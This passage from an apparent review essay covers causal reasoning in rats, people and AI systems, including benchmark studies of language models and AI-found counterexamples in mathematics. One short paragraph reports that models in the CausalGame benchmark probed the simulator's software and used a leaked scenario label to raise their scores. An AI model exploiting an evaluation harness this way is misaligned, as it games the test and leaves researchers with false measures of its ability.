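A simpler experiment gives better evidence that rats know what their actions do. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) let rats press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat dislike one of the two kinds by injecting the rat with a nausea-inducing drug after it ate that kind. When they returned the rats to the lever, they supplied no food. Rats pressed the lever less if they had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn than if they had come to dislike the free ones.

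No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now had a bad result. They had learned separately that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets make them ill, and they had to combine the two. This is a small piece of explicit causal reasoning, and it is the goal-directed control that Dung contrasts with habit. It doesn't require understanding how the lever works.

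With enough practice, an animal can keep performing an action even when it no longer wants the result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. After he made the pellets repulsive, the rats with less training pressed less, but the overtrained rats pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. Whatever the overtrained rats knew about the result of pressing no longer affected what they did.

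Repetition alone doesn't always have this effect. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that rats stayed sensitive to the value of the food after long training if they had two actions that each earned a different food. A rat with only one action and one food has little reason to keep track of which action produces which food.

### Habit and planning in people

People can also act out of habit even when they don't like the result. In 2011 David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind. Those with a strong habit ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they didn't like it. In an earlier diary study by Wood's group, students recorded every hour what they were doing. Between a third and a half of their actions were things they did almost every day in the same setting, often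 while thinking about something else.

But habits are difficult to create in the laboratory. Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to make people insensitive to the value of a reward by giving them more practice, and failed each time. A few days of practice may be too little to create a habit as strong as one formed over years of eating popcorn at the cinema, or people in an experiment may pay more attention than people watching a film.

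Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) looked for both habit and planning in the same decisions. In their experiment, 17 people each played 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30%. On that screen they chose again, and either won money or didn't.

Suppose the left symbol usually leads to a pink screen and the right one to a blue screen. You pick left, happen to land on blue, and win. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will pick left again. Someone who plans will pick right, because that gives a 70% chance of getting back to blue instead of 30%. The participants did some of each. Daw and colleagues described their choices with a formula:

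value of a symbol = w × (value from planning) + (1 − w) × (value from past rewards)

A pure planner would have w = 1 and a creature of habit w = 0. The median participant had a w of 0.39.

That figure depends on the conditions. In a 2013 experiment by Ross Otto and colleagues, people planned less when they did a second task at the same time. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) gave people fuller instructions and found that they planned nearly all the time, so some of what looked like habit may have been confusion about the game. The same people evidently plan more or less depending on how busy they are and how well they understand the task, so we can't treat 0.39 as the share of human behaviour that comes from planning.

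### Acting on less understanding than we think we have

Even when people reason about causes, they may know less than they think. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism. In follow-up studies, people misjudged their knowledge of capital cities much less, and their knowledge of film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits hardly at all.

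People still have some causal model of a lock. They know that turning the right key opens the door and that the wrong key won't. The illusion is about how the mechanism inside works, which they need to know only when the lock breaks.

A technology can also improve without anyone understanding it better. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Moving the weights towards the hub helps because the wheel takes less energy to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a push at the start. The participants formed 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts and passed their last two designs, with the speeds, to the next person in the chain.

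The wheels got faster down the chains. Derex and colleagues also showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, and people late in a chain did no better than those at the beginning. In another 14 chains, people could pass on a written theory as well, but this didn't improve their overall understanding either. Many inherited a theory that covered only one of the two effects, which discouraged them from exploring the other.

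Most of these people had causal theories, but the theories were incomplete or wrong, and progress came from keeping the designs that worked. Using a theory to choose experiments, as Felin and Holweg say the Wright brothers did, is therefore only one way to make progress. The wheel was an easy case for trial and error because it had only four weights to move and there was no risk of a crash.

### Training students to reason about causes

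Explicit causal reasoning can be taught, and *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured what students gained from such training with and without an AI system. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, ran the trial in November 2025 with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. They assigned 13 whole classes to four conditions: causal training (256 students), access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o (197), both (351) or neither (249).

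The training was a game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to lay out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it wouldn't. The other students answered the same questions without teaching or feedback. Everyone then had 45 minutes to recommend, in about 180 words, how their university could get alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. Three trained raters, all master's students, scored each recommendation from 1 to 5.

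The table gives most effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much students' answers ordinarily vary.

| Outcome | Causal training | ChatGPT | Extra effect of having both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why the plan would work | +0.55 SD | None by itself | Positive |
| Specifying when it would fail | +0.85 SD | None by itself | About +0.2 SD |
| Coherent chain of causes and effects | +0.15 SD | +0.45 SD | About +0.5 SD |
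| Raters' score (1 to 5) | None, or slightly negative | +0.86 points | None detected |
| Diversity of ideas within a plan | About +0.5 SD | Small increase | Close to zero |
| Difference from other students' plans | Increase | None detected | None detected |

ChatGPT raised the estimated score from 2.09 to about 2.95. It also brought the recommendations closer to those of three experts (a marketing professor, a manager of the merchandise shop and a former student). Clearer writing and more ideas accounted for part of the gain, but 0.36 points remained after Asirvatham and colleagues controlled for these and other features of the text.

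The training made students' ideas more varied, but the scores don't show whether it made them better. Under the scoring guide, plans earned credit for using many channels, such as reunions and alumni newsletters, and for making it easy to buy, but not for explaining why they should work or admitting where they wouldn't. Plans that included such explanations or admissions scored lower, perhaps because the students had fewer words left for tactics. Plans that differed from everyone else's also scored lower. The university didn't try any of the plans, so there is no way to know whether an unusual one would have sold more merchandise.

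Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a learned skill even when a capable tool is available. The results on diversity of ideas support this, since trained students with ChatGPT kept the benefit of the training. However, the trained students' instructions included a reminder to use what they had learned in the game. The team also measured causal reasoning by having GPT-5 score the texts for the features the game had taught. The trial therefore shows that students can reason this way when prompted, but not how many would have done so unprompted a month later.

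### Whether the capacity is enough

The person eating stale popcorn and the driver who sets off for the office on a Saturday are both agents, though neither is working out what the action will lead to. So an agent doesn't have to reason explicitly about causes each time it acts. Successful habits support this even if slips like the driver's don't count as actions. If brushing one's teeth while thinking about something else didn't count either, a large part of the activity in the students' diaries would have no agent.

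The natural reply is that an agent must be able to reason causally but need not do so all the time. A French speaker still knows French when she is asleep. Similarly, the driver could work out where each road leads, and will do so as soon as she notices her mistake. Adlam and colleagues' definition already requires only the capacity for causal reasoning.

Several findings suggest that the capacity for causal reasoning survives after a habit forms. When Neal and colleagues had people eat with their non-dominant hand, even those with a strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn. In rats, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross (2003) temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, after overtraining. The rats went back to pressing the lever less for food they no longer wanted. They must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, even though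 they had stopped acting on it.

These results support the claim that habitual agents normally have the capacity, but they don't show that something without it would fail to be an agent. In a related experiment that bears on this more directly, Killcross and Coutureau damaged a neighbouring region, the prelimbic cortex, before training rats. These rats ignored a change in the food's value even after little practice, as though they had only habits. Yet they still learned to press for food, and rats with this kind of damage press less once pressing delivers food they no longer want. They pursue food and adjust to results, but they can't work out the result beforehand. The operation seems to have left the rats less capable agents rather than mere mechanisms.

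A defender of the reply also has to say how much capacity is enough. If an agent only needs to know what its own actions produce, Adams and Dickinson's rats qualify after moderate training, as do two-year-olds who have seen someone push the block. If it must also be able to tell a tone it caused from one that just occurred, whether rats are agents depends on an unresolved dispute over experiments with levers and food niches. Moruzzi requires counterfactual reasoning, which would be even harder to establish in a rat. People call rats agents without waiting for the outcome of these experiments, which suggests that they have at most the least demanding of these standards in mind.

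Even that modest capacity makes a practical difference. A rat with only habits has to taste a pellet before it changes its behavior, which does little harm if the pellet is mildly nauseating but would kill the rat if the pellet were lethal.

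## Tests of causal reasoning in AI systems

Researchers can ask a language model about causes directly, whereas psychologists have to infer what a rat knows about them from how it presses levers. But the model's answers are hard to interpret because they may repeat its training text. Researchers have therefore asked models about invented causes as well as familiar ones, let them run their own experiments, and searched for causal information inside the networks.

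### Causal facts found in text

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did surprisingly well on existing tests of causal knowledge. One test names two quantities, such as a weather station's altitude and its average temperature, and asks which affects the other. GPT-4 got 97% of these pairs right from the names alone, about 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method, which analysed measurements of the quantities. The researchers also found signs that the model had seen the test's data during training.

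Matej Zečević and colleagues offered a more modest explanation the same year, calling language models "causal parrots". Many texts mention that it gets colder as you climb, so a model that learns which words usually follow others will learn to write that altitude affects temperature, as it learns any other common statement. In their view, models repeat causal knowledge that people put into the text, so we shouldn't expect them to handle causal relationships that nobody has written about.

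Most people also learned from others that smoking causes cancer, and they can still reason about it. So the parrot argument doesn't rule out causal reasoning in models, but it shows that we can't test for it with questions about familiar causes.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed two tests to prevent models from answering from memory. One of them, Corr2Cause, describes correlations among variables with names like A, B and C, and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B are unrelated but each correlates with C, and there are no hidden causes, then A and B must both be causes of C. The 17 language models tested in 2023 did little better than guessing. Further training on such questions raised scores a lot, but scores fell when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

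The other test, CLadder, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering Pearl's three levels. Each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder therefore tests formal reasoning by a model that already has all the information it needs. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 originally answered 52.2% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 62.0%.

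### High scores and shortcuts

Newer models do far better on CLadder. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's question-writing program to produce 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of them right when it reasoned before answering. New questions rule out memorised answers, but Clarke and colleagues argue that the scores are still weak evidence of causal reasoning, because every set of questions from the program contains the same patterns.

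Many of the questions give the chance of an outcome without a treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. A solver can nearly always answer correctly by comparing the first two numbers and ignoring the causal graph, even when the question contains seven numbers. This method would fail on a question about the barometer, since storms are more common when the needle is low but pushing it down doesn't cause one. The program almost never generates questions like this. For another type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect".

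Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many small decision rules, on features such as question length and which of the first two numbers in the question is larger. The random forest scored 87% without using the causal graph.

| | All questions | Average effect of an intervention | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 97% | 49% |
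| GPT-4 | 71% | 99% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81% | 96% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 95% | 99.6% | 94% |

The scores in the last column are evidence in the models' favour. A question of this type might state that an alarm rings if there is smoke or heat, add that there was only smoke, and ask whether the alarm would have rung without the smoke. The random forest did no better than guessing on these questions, so its shortcuts can't explain a score of 94%. GPT-5.5 might still have learned subtler patterns, because copies of CLadder are widely available online. Four smaller language models mostly started near chance, and all scored above 94% overall after training on 16,000 published examples.

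Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, which they take as a sign that the models don't reason from the graph. But someone who reasons well about causes might also do nearly as well, because without a graph it is sensible to assume that nothing hidden distorts the comparison, and in these questions that assumption usually gives the right answer. Removing numbers needed to calculate the answer gave a stronger result. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, so some of their correct answers must come from the wording or from general knowledge.

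Small changes in wording could also greatly affect accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did so after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". It was correct only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question with different nouns.

Finally, Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, an independent set of counterfactual questions, and asked for one-word answers. Every OpenAI model they tested scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%, while the random forest scored 79%. The models' similar scores are odd because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ greatly on almost every other test. The format of the questions may partly explain the similarity.

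Other researchers compare models' causal judgements with people's. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each occur on half of all days, independently, and that either makes the lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained is 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the chance to 1/2, because the sprinkler already explains the wet lawn. People typically adjust too little. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude made this kind of adjustment but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that most applied the stated causal rules more strictly than people did. People seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned, such as a neighbour with a hose, and doing so is often sensible in everyday life.

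### Learning to experiment by watching

In all these tests, someone else has already gathered the evidence. Felin and Holweg's criticism concerns cases where nobody has. Pearl's hierarchy seems to support them, since it suggests that a system trained only on records can't get beyond the first level. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by training an agent that could only watch.

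Each trial used a new system of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the intervention that would best achieve it. The learner trained by predicting the expert's next action from records of these trials and never acted on a system itself.

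In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act for itself on systems where E depended mainly on D. It tried out the variables as the expert had done, and when its goal was to raise E, it used D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than those of several simpler strategies, including following correlations and repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

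In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the learner experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen the expert test. It did much worse when the researchers let it observe a new system but not intervene. It had learned from the records how to experiment and use the results, but it could learn about each new system only by intervening.

Training on past data does not show that a system cannot intervene, because data it receives passively can include records of experiments. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the results in a scientific paper do not become mere observations when we read the paper instead of writing it. The internet contains many such records, including accounts of programmers who found a fault by changing one thing at a time. A learner can pick up a method from these records and apply it to a system they don't describe.

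This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog. In that example, the expert knew where the prize was, but the records omitted that knowledge. The expert in this experiment knew only what it had learned during the trial, so the records contained everything that explained its choices. The result also supports Hunter's suggestion that a system that can learn to predict the next word could learn to predict the next appropriate action.

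Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a word game, one feature of an object earned a reward, and the player could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which. After four worked examples in which, say, only colour or shape had mattered, the model could discover that texture mattered in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

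These were small systems with only a few possible actions. The learner copied an experimental routine and, unlike the Wright brothers, didn't have to work out what to vary and measure. Lampinen and colleagues also expect systems trained by acting will usually learn more robust strategies than those trained only by watching.

What a model can learn about causes by watching others also depends on how those others behave. A driving program might learn to move off whenever the car beside it does, because both drivers respond to the same green light. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) simulated groups of agents and made the demonstrators act at random part of the time. Models trained on their records recovered causal relationships more accurately when the demonstrators acted at random more often, because random actions don't depend on hidden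 intentions. For a given amount of randomness, adding an explicit causal graph mostly made no difference, but it helped when the model could see only part of the scene or had to deal with a new layout.

### Language models and the blicket machine

An agent that experiments also has to choose informative tests and draw the right conclusions from them. The blicket task, which preschool children handle well, can measure both. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that causal reasoning, including this task, was the weakest area for Google's language model LaMDA. It suggested that such learning may require exploring the real world and can't come from language alone.

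*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game. The player puts objects on a machine or takes them off, one at a time, and has up to 32 steps to discover which ones are blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine starts when any one blicket is on it or only when all of them are. With four objects, there are 2⁴ possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. With eight objects, there are 512.

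The models systematically did worse when the machine needed all the blickets. That rule isn't inherently harder, since a program that always chose the most informative test discovered both rules in about the same number of steps. Some models explored less efficiently than a player that acted at random. Bad exploration was only part of the problem, because most models still made mistakes when GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the results of the most informative tests.

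Human adults also tend to assume that one cause is enough, while four-year-olds accept that more than one is needed when the evidence favours it. The models may have picked up the adults' bias from text that adults wrote. GX-Chen and colleagues countered the bias by having the models list many hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models did equally well on both rules.

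In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a four-object version to adults and several newer models, and let both choose their own tests. The table shows the share of trials in which they identified both the blickets and the rule.

| | All blickets needed | Any blicket is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
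| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on the harder rule, and it needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the best human players, but they defined those players as people who had made no mistakes, so no model could have outperformed them.

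In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved both rules in every run. The bias seen in 2025 was therefore not a permanent feature of systems that learn from human text. The results are also evidence that a system can learn to do this task from language, at least when the machine exists only in text.

### Designing a controlled experiment

Every blicket in the blicket task acts on the machine directly, but in many other systems one cause works through another. Suppose A affects B and B affects Y. Changing A will change Y, so a simple experiment makes A look like a direct cause. An experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A to see that A affects Y only through B.

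*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, and estimate how strong each effect is. The model has a limited budget for observations and experiments, and experiments use more of it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given the results of properly controlled experiments, and in 9 when the experiments hadn't held the other variables fixed. So it could usually interpret good evidence but had trouble noticing that evidence was bad. It rarely produced good evidence on its own. In another study, a budget 125 times larger raised a model's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the model used it to test more variables and still ran almost no controlled experiments.

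Across nearly 3,800 runs with 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to experiment design and the rest to inference. Their method probably inflates the first figure, because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong and treats a variable as untested if the model judged it from observations alone. But Claude succeeded 14 times out of 15 with good evidence, which also suggests that experiment design is the larger problem and doesn't depend on how errors are counted.

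In one comparison, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. Three models that never ran them unprompted began to do so when the researchers gave them a written five-step procedure, but they succeeded only 87%, 73% and 40% of the time.

A perfect score does not by itself prove explicit causal reasoning. Liu and colleagues also ran a conventional statistical routine that screens the variables, runs a controlled experiment on each candidate and applies a standard test. It succeeded in 299 of 300 trials, but its designers had done the causal reasoning in advance. GPT-6 Astra had no such routine in its instructions, so it had to devise a method or recall one from its training, then fit it to a system it had not encountered before. Human scientists mostly recall their methods too. The parrot argument is weak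 here because the model could have read about controlled experiments but not about the answer.

Liu and colleagues' systems contain no hidden causes, whereas *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives players misleading evidence. Players design drones by deciding how well to protect each part, and they can inspect only the drones that return. They may send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. In one scenario, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so a broken antenna makes a drone more likely to return. Most of the returning drones have damaged antennas, and a player could wrongly conclude that the antenna needs more protection.

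The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, brought back 68% of its drones, while the best possible designs would have brought back 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the model's written report, so most of the decent designs probably came from trial and error. Chen and colleagues published these results in July 2026, but the best model they tested dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

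Some models also probed the simulator's software and identified their scenario from a label it leaked. This raised survival by an average of 18.5 points on the affected trials, until the researchers fixed the leak. A model that does this pursues its goal quite resourcefully but learns very little about what brings drones down.

### Inside the network

Researchers can also look for causal information in a network's internal activity. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The model almost always predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening move the researchers had removed from its training data.

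Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares. This shows that the first network contains the information, but the network might not use it, just as the overtrained rats still knew what the lever produced but no longer acted on that knowledge.

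The researchers therefore altered the internal activity until the probe reported a disc of the opposite colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. This intervention showed that the internal board is one of the causes of the predictions. Whether a network represents causes is a separate question, but this one does have something like a world model, since it keeps track of how each move changes the board.

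Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the principle that governs what it predicts. They trained one on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Those orbits follow Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned the law, a little extra training should have enabled it to predict the forces too. After that training, the forces it predicted instead fitted a nonsensical formula, which changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

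Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so predicting orbits doesn't require the law of gravitation, though working out what would happen to a planet if the sun lost half its mass does. The network had learned to predict undisturbed orbits because that was what its training rewarded. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on Othello. After a little extra training to report the board, the networks often got the discs wrong but still gave a position with the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding, because a network can represent the board and still rely most heavily on whatever helps it predict the next move.

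Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes the term "fractured understanding" for this kind of patchy competence. On his account, a system understands something if its internal model captures real regularities in that thing, corresponds to it in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but with many pieces that each work locally instead of a few general principles. This would explain why a network can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one.

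### What the tests establish about each sense of causal understanding

Sensitivity to consequences is the easiest of the three senses to demonstrate, and Lampinen and colleagues' learner has it. Its network did not change after training, and neither did the program that steered a boat the wrong way when someone crossed the rudder cables. But the learner tests its controls before using them, so if someone crossed its cables, the tests would turn out differently and it would choose differently. A system can therefore keep adapting after training if the training taught it to experiment. The language models that solved the blicket game also adapted by experimenting.

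There is also good evidence that AI systems form implicit causal models, but each model covers only a limited range of changes. Othello-GPT's internal model of the board covers legal moves and some positions that legal play can't produce. The orbit network's model covers the motion of undisturbed planets but apparently not the forces on them. The theorems on robust agents lead us to expect such limits, because they show that a system must have a full causal model only if it copes with every local change.

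The best evidence of explicit causal reasoning comes from the experiments GPT-6 Astra ran on unfamiliar systems, and GPT-5.5's answers to counterfactual questions provide some as well. The evidence is weaker for most other models, which can usually draw the right conclusion from a good experiment but don't run one unprompted.

Someone who reasons explicitly should also give the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. GPT-5.2 didn't always do this on CLadder. It always got one question right and nearly always got a near-copy of it wrong. Random slips can't explain that pattern, so the model must have been responding to a difference in wording that had no bearing on the answer.

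## What AI systems have found by search in practice

Controlled tests use problems whose answers the researchers already know, so unsolved problems test Felin and Holweg's claim about novelty more directly. Several AI systems given unsolved problems have found something new since 2025, but it is harder to tell from these discoveries than from controlled tests whether the systems reason about causes.

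### Propose, test and keep

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs that solve a given problem. It keeps a pool of programs and improves it in rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs, an automatic scorer called the evaluator rates the new versions, and the best ones join the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection.

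Suppose we want to place nine points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 cm apart. We describe the problem in words, write a simple program that puts the points in a row, and write an evaluator that counts the pairs. The language model might then propose these changes, one after another:

| Arrangement the program produces | Pairs 1 cm apart |
|---|---|
| Nine points in a row | 8 |
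| A 3-by-3 square grid | 12 |
| The same grid, slanted so that each square becomes a diamond with a 1 cm diagonal | 16 |
| Three separate triangles with 1 cm sides | 9 |
| The three triangles, moved so that their matching corners are also 1 cm apart | 18 |

A search that kept only the best program would throw out the triangles when they scored 9 and might never reach 18. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances high scores against variety in the pool, for example in the programs' length or complexity.

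The language model doesn't need to change between rounds, because it can propose better programs when it is given better ones. If we rewrote the evaluator to reward arrangements with few pairs, the pool would fill with different programs. The loop as a whole is therefore sensitive to consequences, though it doesn't have to represent why diamonds score higher than squares.

Felin argued that searching through combinations of ideas requires a theory to pick out the promising ones. AlphaEvolve relies instead on a language model whose guesses are better than random edits and an evaluator that rejects bad guesses with little compute. But people have to write the evaluator, and that can be hard. For example, if the evaluator didn't require nine different points, a program could put three points on each corner of one triangle and score 27. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts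 using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

Some evaluators also test the physical world. If an evaluator times each program on a real chip, every round is an experiment on that chip. The loop then learns from the results of its own actions, which puts it on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, along with the bandit program.

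### A conjecture that most experts believed

The nine-point puzzle is a small case of a famous problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points in a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edge then has 12 others one unit away instead of 4, which gives about 6n pairs. With more points, finer grids do better still, but only slightly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the largest possible number of pairs is n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows.

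In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added software for searching through proof strategies. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

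*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom, Sawin and six other mathematicians, simplifies the proof and comments on it. The points of a square grid form a number system, the Gaussian integers, and the new proof replaces it with larger number systems. Sawin explains why this was hard to find. The natural approach of choosing one larger system and taking more and more points from it gives the same result that Erdős got from the grid, whichever system is chosen. Nothing in those results suggests that changing the system helps, so someone extrapolating from them would have given up on larger systems. The model instead kept the size limit on its numbers fixed and moved to ever larger systems, which worked.

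Human extrapolation seems to have delayed the discovery. Mathematicians had proved that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, and OpenAI's announcement lists this among the evidence that had favoured it, but the conjecture fails for ordinary distance. LeConte made a similar mistake when he extended a pattern among birds to machines with engines. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he had thought a little about the problem but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

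OpenAI's model presumably trained on texts that mostly treated Erdős's conjecture as true, yet most of its recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633, by contrast, would have repeated the majority view and called Galileo deluded. We can explain the search for a counterexample without assuming that OpenAI's model believed the conjecture was false. Gowers suggests that AI can try hard to prove unlikely statements because it has less need than people do to ration its time. An unlikely idea is worth trying when the attempt takes few resources, as in the calculation about the Wright brothers' experiments.

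A defender of Felin and Holweg could reply that the model only recombined published ideas. Most of the tools were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes mathematicians with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thinks a proof would have needed a major new idea. He guesses that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find this argument.

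These are good reasons not to compare the result with the invention of a new branch of mathematics. But they don't show that AI can't produce anything new, because human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known tools. Gowers says he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

### Three points that land in the same place

The second result came in July 2026. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

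In three dimensions, the conjecture is about rules that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose a rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. The counterexample never confuses neighbours, but it sends all three of these points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

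(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

Anyone can check this by hand. The last of its three formulas, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point and also gives 0 at the other two.

Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the rule in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For it to work, more than 1,300 coefficients in a long calculation must all cancel to zero, but a formula of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the rule.

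Tao then explains why such a rule can exist. Suppose we multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one and get (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). The linear factor could have been t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, so three different inputs give the same output. But if we know which root belonged to the linear factor and change the inputs very slightly, the roots move so little that we can still tell them apart. The rule therefore gives different outputs for inputs that are close together, although it can give the same output for inputs that are far apart. A further step shows that the possible inputs can fill ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

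### Why mathematical success says little about causes

These discoveries are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't find anything new, but much weaker evidence about causal reasoning, because mathematics has no causes to intervene on. For example, the positions of a set of points logically determine how many pairs are one unit apart, so nobody can change that number without moving the points.

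A theorem has no hidden common cause like the air pressure that both moved the barometer's needle and brought the storm. The gap between seeing and doing therefore never appears, as it did for the barometer (0.8 against 0.3), so a system that always confused the two could still prove theorems.

Mathematicians ask what would happen if an assumption were different, as they did when they measured distance in other ways. This resembles a counterfactual question, but they answer it by deduction from rules they have chosen. Explicit causal reasoning also involves deduction, because someone with a causal model must still work out what follows from it. The proofs are good evidence that AI can do this deduction. They don't show that it can discover which causal model is right, which was the hard part for the language models that had to design controlled experiments.

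### Choosing questions before a diagnosis

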